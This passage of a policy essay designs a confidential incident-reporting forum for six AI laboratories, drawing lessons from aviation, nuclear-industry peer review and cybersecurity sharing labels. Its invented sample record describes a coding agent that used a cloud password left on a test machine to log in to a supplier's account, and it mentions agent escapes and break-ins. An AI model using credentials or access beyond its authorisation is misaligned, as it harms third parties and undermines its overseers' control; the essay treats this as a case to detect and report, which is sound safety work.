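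Rates are also harder to compare for AI agents. Flights are similar enough for analysts to count warnings per 10,000 of them, though the figures for Reagan airport show that even this can mislead. Runs of an AI agent may last a minute or a day, and may involve different tools and permissions. If one laboratory reports five escapes per 10,000 runs and another reports fifty, the first may have given its agents easier tasks.

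Pilots and AI engineers also have different incentives to report. A pilot reports partly to avoid a fine or a suspension. AI engineers have no comparable licence to protect, and they may fear their employer more than a regulator. The safe harbours GovAI proposed would protect companies, but an engineer reporting a problem without her employer's approval would need separate protection.

The comparison with aviation works best for things that several laboratories share. Irregular's open internet connection affected tests of several companies' models, much as the placement of Route 4 endangered any airline's flights landing on runway 33. A warning about a contractor, a testing tool or a cloud service can help every laboratory that uses it, often without revealing anything about a model. Laboratories can also search their stored test transcripts for events that nobody reported, as the NTSB did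 with radar records.

Aviation also has investigators who can examine an accident independently of the regulator. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends a similar agency for AI, along with mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. It counts only events that cause harm as incidents. The Reagan case supports the proposal for an agency, because it took an independent investigator, the NTSB, to compare the FAA's, the Army's and the airline's records. But the NTSB did this only after 67 people had died. An AI agency would also act late if it could investigate only harmful events, so it would need the power to investigate a series of near misses, including any that the responsible company had decided were within the rules.

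## Designing a forum for six laboratories: a worked example

At Reagan airport, controllers told the FAA about a dangerous helicopter route, but nobody at the FAA had to give them an answer. Six AI laboratories can avoid that failure if they first agree which decisions their forum should help with and who at each laboratory can make them:

| Decision | Who can make it | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|
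| Change a filter or add training examples | Safeguards lead | A test that reproduces the problem, and the results of any fixes |
| Stop or repair an evaluation | Evaluation lead | A description of the fault, and a way to search old transcripts for it |
| Replace a password or cut off a supplier | Head of security | The name of the supplier or tool, and what the agent or attacker did with it |

Competition law requires each laboratory to decide its release dates alone, so the list leaves them out. The list also determines who attends. The safeguards lead and the evaluation lead go to meetings, and the head of security replaces one of them when a warning concerns a supplier. Policy officers and lawyers read a summary afterwards.

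### Seven design choices

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, rail, nuclear power and healthcare. Its framework has seven dimensions, each a choice that the founders of a reporting system have to make:

| Dimension and options | Choice for this forum | Evidence for the choice |
|---|---|---|
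| Policy goal: learning or accountability | Learning | Fair. Few systems pursue both, because the threat of a fine deters people from reporting |
| Who submits and who receives reports | The laboratories and their testing contractors submit. Named leads receive | Fair. In healthcare and aviation, different groups notice different incidents |
| Type of incident: safety, security or rights | Safety and security together | Thin. Other industries usually separate them, but one AI incident can involve both |
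| Level of risk: hazards, situations, near misses or harm | Near misses and harm, plus hazards that other members may share | Good in hospitals, untested in AI |
| Enforcement: voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mixed. It worked in aviation and mostly failed in rail |
| Anonymity: open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential. Only the convener knows the sender | Thin. Most research concerns individuals and not companies |
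| What happens after a report: sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing, then a check on what recipients did | Thin. AI has no agreed methods for investigating incidents |

In the study's terms, a hazard is a flaw in a system, and a situation arises when the flaw meets the outside world. In the example below, the password left on a test machine is a hazard, and a situation arises once an agent can reach it.

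One reason to include near misses is that, in a hospital study, about 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a forum that accepted only harmful events would miss most of what its members could learn.

The US railroad regulator modelled a confidential reporting system on aviation's and had NASA run it, as NASA does for aviation. Only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Six laboratories that already share a confidentiality agreement are easier to recruit than 800 railroads, but they can also lose interest if they think the forum is ineffective.

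Vague definitions also let companies leave incidents out of their reports. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. This forum therefore needs definitions that an engineer can apply without a lawyer. For example, members report any case in which an agent used a password, account or machine it was not authorised to use, whether or not the agent was in a test.

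The study did not compare the costs and benefits of incident reporting, so it can't show whether a forum is worth having. That depends on how much work the forum takes and what its members change because of it.

### A one-page incident record

All six laboratories report incidents on the same form. The record below describes an invented incident involving a test machine, a ready-made computer environment for testing agents. A real record would name the machine's supplier, because recipients need to know whether they use that supplier.

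| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 17, version 2. TLP:AMBER+STRICT. The convener may send this to safety and security staff at all six members, and may warn the supplier |
| Dates | Happened 4 April. Noticed 5 April. Version 1 sent 6 April, version 2 sent 8 April |
| Kind | Incident. An agent acted outside its authorised limits. No known harm |
| Systems affected | Supplier X's test machine for coding agents, version 3.2. Probably any agent that can run commands on it |
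| What happened | We asked an agent to repair a program. It found a cloud password that the supplier had left on the machine, logged in to the supplier's account and listed the files there. It opened none of them |
| Conditions | The agent had internet access and could not finish the task with the files we had given it |
| How often | 7 of 400 runs |
| How to check | Look for the file named in the attachment. Search transcripts since 1 February for the attached login command |
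| Fixes tried | Telling the agent not to use passwords it finds: 3 of 400 runs, which could be chance. Deleting the password and blocking outside connections: 0 of 400 |
| Still unknown | Whether anybody else has used the password |
| Who should act | Evaluation leads at laboratories that use this machine, by 10 April |
| Questions | To the convener, who will pass them to the sender |

The laboratory sent version 1 before it had tried any fixes. That version contained only the dates, the affected machine, what had happened and how to check for it, which was enough for another laboratory to start searching. A field for what is still unknown lets the sender report an incident before it has finished investigating.

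The form records the date of the incident separately from the date somebody noticed it because slow detection and slow warning have different remedies. A laboratory can notice incidents sooner with better monitoring and send warnings sooner with faster legal clearance.

The form has no field for blame, which would add legal risk without helping anyone delete a password.

### Separating urgent warnings from patterns and noise

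Each laboratory does a first sort itself and sends only events that might matter to someone else, because the forum could not read tens of thousands of them. Suppose each then sends ten records a year. The convener sorts all 60 with the following rule:

1. Could another member have the same problem now, and could it do harm before the next scheduled meeting? If so, the record is an urgent warning. The convener telephones the people who can act that day and arranges a call.
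2. If not, is the record new to at least one member, or is it the third similar record in a year? If so, it is part of a pattern. The convener puts it in the next written update.
3. Otherwise, the record is noise for now. The convener stores it where members can search for it, and nobody has to read it.

Record 17 is urgent because other laboratories may be using the same machine. The first message on the OpenAI agents' board, about a missing file, would probably not have been urgent, but it would have gone into the written update because it was new to the other laboratories.

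The convener will make mistakes, especially with records that look trivial. Every quarter she rereads the stored records alongside the new ones, because three seemingly minor records from three laboratories may have the same cause. With about 30 stored records a year, this takes her an afternoon.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a safety body that the American nuclear industry set up for itself, sorts its event reports by how much members have to do about them. Reports at Levels 1 and 2 set standards for every member, Level 3 adds guidance, and members may use Level 4 as they see fit. The laboratories have not agreed to let anyone set standards for them, so this forum sorts its reports by urgency instead.

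### Labels that control who sees a record

The label on record 17 comes from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which cybersecurity teams have used for about twenty years to tell recipients how far they may pass something on. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) defines the labels, and the last column gives their use in this forum:

| Label | Who may see the information | Use in this forum |
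|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it or attend the meeting | A dangerous flaw, while members decide whom to tell |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Most records |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves | Warnings that customers have to act on |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels | Patterns that could help government institutes and other developers |
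| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Published lessons |

If a cautious lawyer labels everything RED, the warnings may protect nobody, because a safeguards lead who receives one can't show it to the engineers who maintain her filter. She can show them a warning labeled AMBER+STRICT. She may also use it to protect her customers, as long as she doesn't give them the record.

If a laboratory sends the convener a record labelled AMBER+STRICT, she may not pass it to the other members without the laboratory's permission. Record 17 therefore includes that permission beside the label. A record labelled GREEN needs a note defining "community", because recipients will otherwise assume it means everyone who works in cybersecurity.

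Sharing information in speech is riskier than sharing it in writing. By default, participants treat anything said without a label as CLEAR, so if an engineer forgets the label, her listeners may repeat what she said anywhere. The rules allow an organiser to set a different default, and this convener sets it to AMBER+STRICT at the start of every meeting.

The labels also have no legal force, according to CISA. If a member leaks a record, the others need a signed confidentiality agreement to do anything about it.

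### From the warning to the repair

Like the NASA analysts who handle pilots' reports, the convener is neither a competitor nor a regulator. She learns who sent a record, asks the sender any questions that would help recipients, and removes the sender's name. Removing the name gives only modest protection among six members, so she shows the sender the final version before anyone else sees it. A laboratory that doesn't mind being named can say so and answer questions directly.

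She keeps a private list of the suppliers and testing tools each laboratory uses, and the night telephone numbers of the people who can act, so she knows whom to call. The members don't see each other's entries because these could reveal what a rival is working on.

Her call about record 17 includes the sender and the other two laboratories that use the machine. It ends with a list of actions, each with one owner and a date:

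- The convener asks the supplier to cancel the password on 8 April.
- The evaluation lead at each of the other two laboratories searches its transcripts by 10 April.
- The head of security at the sender's laboratory asks the supplier for its login records by 10 April.
- The convener tells the sender what everybody found by 13 April.

The report back might read: "Both laboratories had the password on their machines. One found 11 logins in its transcripts and has stopped the test. The supplier has cancelled the password and found no other logins." The sender learns that the hour it spent writing the record was worthwhile, which gives it a reason to send another. If a laboratory decides to do nothing, its evaluation lead gives a reason in one sentence, and the convener closes the action.

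Patterns can wait for a quarterly meeting. Two weeks beforehand, each laboratory writes down what it has seen that the other five probably have not. The convener combines the answers with her stored records, cuts whatever all six already know, and sends out a two-page summary one week before the meeting. This leaves time at the meeting to discuss overdue actions and disagreements, such as whether two similar records have the same cause.

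### Comparing the cost of two schedules

The monthly call described earlier, with four people from each laboratory, takes 1,152 person-hours a year, while the new forum takes 300. Two people from each laboratory attend four meetings a year and spend four hours on each, including preparation and follow-up, which comes to 6 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 192 person-hours. The forum also holds six three-hour calls a year about urgent warnings, each with two people from each of three laboratories, which adds 6 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 108 person-hours.

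Suppose one usable item saves 40 hours of work at each of three laboratories, or 120 hours altogether. The number of items needed to break even is the yearly hours divided by 120, rounded up. All these inputs are assumptions, and the table changes them one at a time:

| Assumption | Monthly calls | Quarterly meetings and urgent calls |
|---|---|---|
| Members' meeting hours only | 1,152 hours, 10 items | 300 hours, 3 items |
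| The same, but an item saves only 10 hours at each laboratory | 1,152 hours, 39 items | 300 hours, 10 items |
| An item saves 40 hours again, and both forums add a convener and lawyers | 2,292 hours, 20 items | 1,440 hours, 12 items |

The last row is based on a half-time convener working 900 hours a year and 40 hours from a lawyer at each laboratory. The convener might spend 300 hours on records, 120 on urgent warnings, 160 on the quarterly meetings, and 320 following up on actions and updating her lists.

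The convener's salary weakens the claim that the new forum is cheap. Including her time, the forum would take 1,440 hours a year, compared with 1,152 for monthly calls without a convener. But it would take less time from staff who understand the laboratories' filters, who are harder to hire than a convener. Each of its 12 attendees would spend about 25 hours a year on it, while the monthly calls would take 48 hours from each of 24. The convener should also produce more usable items, because it will be her job to ask what a warning means and whether anyone has acted on it. If she doesn't produce more, the members would be better off contacting each other directly from a shared list of telephone numbers.

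Neither schedule includes the legal work of setting up a forum. The members could avoid much of it by extending the Frontier Model Forum's existing agreement to cover incidents and near misses, and asking that organisation to employ the convener.

Usable items can also prevent harm, in addition to saving work. Suppose an agent's break-in at another company would cost everyone involved $10 million in total, and a usable item lowers the chance of one by 1 in 200. The item then prevents $50,000 of expected harm, or 250 hours at $200 an hour. Including the saved work, each item is worth 370 hours, and the new forum with its convener breaks even at four items a year instead of twelve. If the item lowers the chance by only 1 in 2,000, the forum breaks even at ten. Nobody knows the right figure for this reduction, and a convener who can choose it afterwards can justify any forum, so the members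 should agree on one before they start.

### Why meet when nobody has news

The best argument for regular meetings is that people need to trust each other before an emergency begins. When an agent breaks into another company, an engineer may have only an unconfirmed suspicion and a few strange lines in a log. If she tells someone at a rival laboratory, that person could leak the story or treat her guess as an admission. She is more likely to call someone she has met several times, and that person is more likely to believe her.

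Cases in other fields give this argument some support. The US government's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative had been running for about four months when the Log4j emergency began, and its members reportedly worked well together during it. OpenAI, by contrast, first approached Hugging Face after the July attack only as a customer. Two security engineers who knew each other might have compared logs that day.

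This argument justifies some regular contact, but not necessarily twelve status calls a year. The university researchers who worked better together had done a project together, which builds more trust than listening to each other's updates. The forum therefore holds all four of its meetings, and when no one has news it runs an exercise. The convener describes an invented incident and asks each laboratory whom it would call, what it could share within an hour and who would have to approve that. Twice a year she calls the night numbers without warning to see who answers.

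Members will know each other least at the start, so the forum could meet monthly for its first three months. The two extra meetings would take 6 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 96 hours, which is reasonable because the evaluation leads would meet each other before anything goes wrong.

### When peer reviews have consequences

In this forum, a laboratory that ignores every warning gets only a reminder. An industry can choose stronger enforcement, as nuclear companies did when they founded INPO in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. They had realised that a disaster at one plant could ruin them all.

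The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered whether oil companies should copy INPO, and described how INPO inspected nuclear plants around 2010. About 20 people, some on loan from other nuclear companies, spent two weeks at each site and graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting.

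The industry's mutual insurer also used the grades to set premiums, charging better plants less, and it would probably have considered withdrawing cover from a company that left INPO. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling called this a tremendous financial incentive. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) instead credited chief executives' involvement and harsh but private reviews. These explanations are hard to separate because every member faced both kinds of pressure.

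In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The federal regulator then shut the plant down, and a panel that INPO convened condemned the owner's plan to reopen it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer review had consequences here, but they took more than three years and required help from a regulator that could close the plant.

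American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent by 2010. They also had fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably contributed, but regulation also changed, owners had their own reasons to keep profitable reactors running, and every plant belonged to INPO, so there was no comparison group. Critics at the Union of Concerned Scientists have accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

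In its chapter of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO argues that frank conversation depends on confidentiality. Members may not use its reports for competitive advantage and should keep them out of lawsuits. INPO offers no measurement of how much this helps. The confidentiality also has limits. The insurer receives INPO's evaluation reports, and when INPO discovers that a plant has broken a federal rule, it tells the owner first. If the owner doesn't report the violation, INPO makes sure the regulator learns of it.

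Attaching consequences to incidents could make laboratories act on more of the warnings they receive, but also send fewer. Suppose members send 40 items a year and recipients act on 30 per cent of them, which makes 12 changes. If the convener starts grading laboratories on their incidents, recipients may work harder and act on 60 per cent. Members would then need to send only 20 items to produce 12 changes, but if they send 15, the number of changes falls to nine.

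INPO can accept some loss of candour because its inspectors visit plants and can see problems that staff don't report. This forum has no inspectors and relies on what its members report, so grading them on their incidents would discourage them from reporting. Inspections like INPO's would also take far more than a half-time convener. INPO has about 375 staff, borrows some 650 more people a year for short assignments, and costs about $110 million a year, or $5 million for each of its 22 members.

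The forum can attach consequences to follow-up instead. Every six months, the convener sends each chief executive a one-page letter showing how many actions the laboratory has finished late and how it compares with the other five, without naming them. She doesn't copy INPO's private meeting because gathering rival chief executives would worry the competition lawyers, especially after the lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow down. A laboratory looks bad in the letter if it ignores warnings, but not if it sends many of its own.

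*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al.) proposes a reciprocity rule, under which only developers that provide information receive it. This discourages free-riding, but applying it to urgent warnings could leave the public exposed to a flaw that the forum already knows about. It could also punish a laboratory that had little to report that year. This forum therefore applies the rule only to patterns, and counts test results and answers to questions as contributions. A laboratory that provides none of these for six months stops receiving the written updates, but the convener still calls it about urgent problems.

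### Measuring whether the forum works

The convener can calculate three measures from the records and the action list. Members can game each of them:

| Measure | How a member could game it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items that led a recipient to change a model, test, safeguard or decision | Count a trivial change, or send only warnings that are easy to act on | An outside reviewer reads ten items chosen at random and asks what changed |
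| Median time from event to warning | Give the date somebody noticed the event as the date it happened, or leave out slow cases | Compare some records with system logs, and report the slowest case as well |
| Share of members that contributed in the last six months | Send one worthless item before the deadline | Count only items that were new to at least one recipient |

The convener should report the three measures together, along with the number of items and the hours members spent, because a high score on one measure can hide a failure on another. Even if all six members contribute and warnings take only two days, the forum has achieved little if nobody acts on them. Recipients might act on 90 per cent of items when only one laboratory sends any, in which case the forum depends on that laboratory's red team.

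With only 30 items a year, one extra action changes the first measure by about 3 percentage points, so a rise from 40 to 50 per cent means that recipients acted on three more items. Members would learn more from reading those three items than from the percentage.

### An end date

The forum closes two years after it starts unless at least four of the six members vote to renew it. Without an end date, each member may keep attending because leaving would look like a lack of interest in safety, even if all six privately think the meetings are useless.

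Before the vote, the convener compares the number of items that recipients acted on in the past year with the break-even number that the members agreed on at the start. If they chose twelve and recipients acted on five, the case for closing the forum is strong, unless one of the five prevented something serious. Members can also renew only the parts that work, for example by keeping the urgent calls and dropping the quarterly meetings.

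An end date can itself discourage sharing, because laboratories in the sharing game have less reason to share if they expect the game to finish soon. The members therefore vote on renewal three months before the forum is due to close. A vote to renew ends the uncertainty. If they vote against it, sharing suffers only in the last three months, which the convener can use to finish open actions and give each safeguards lead the other five leads' telephone numbers.
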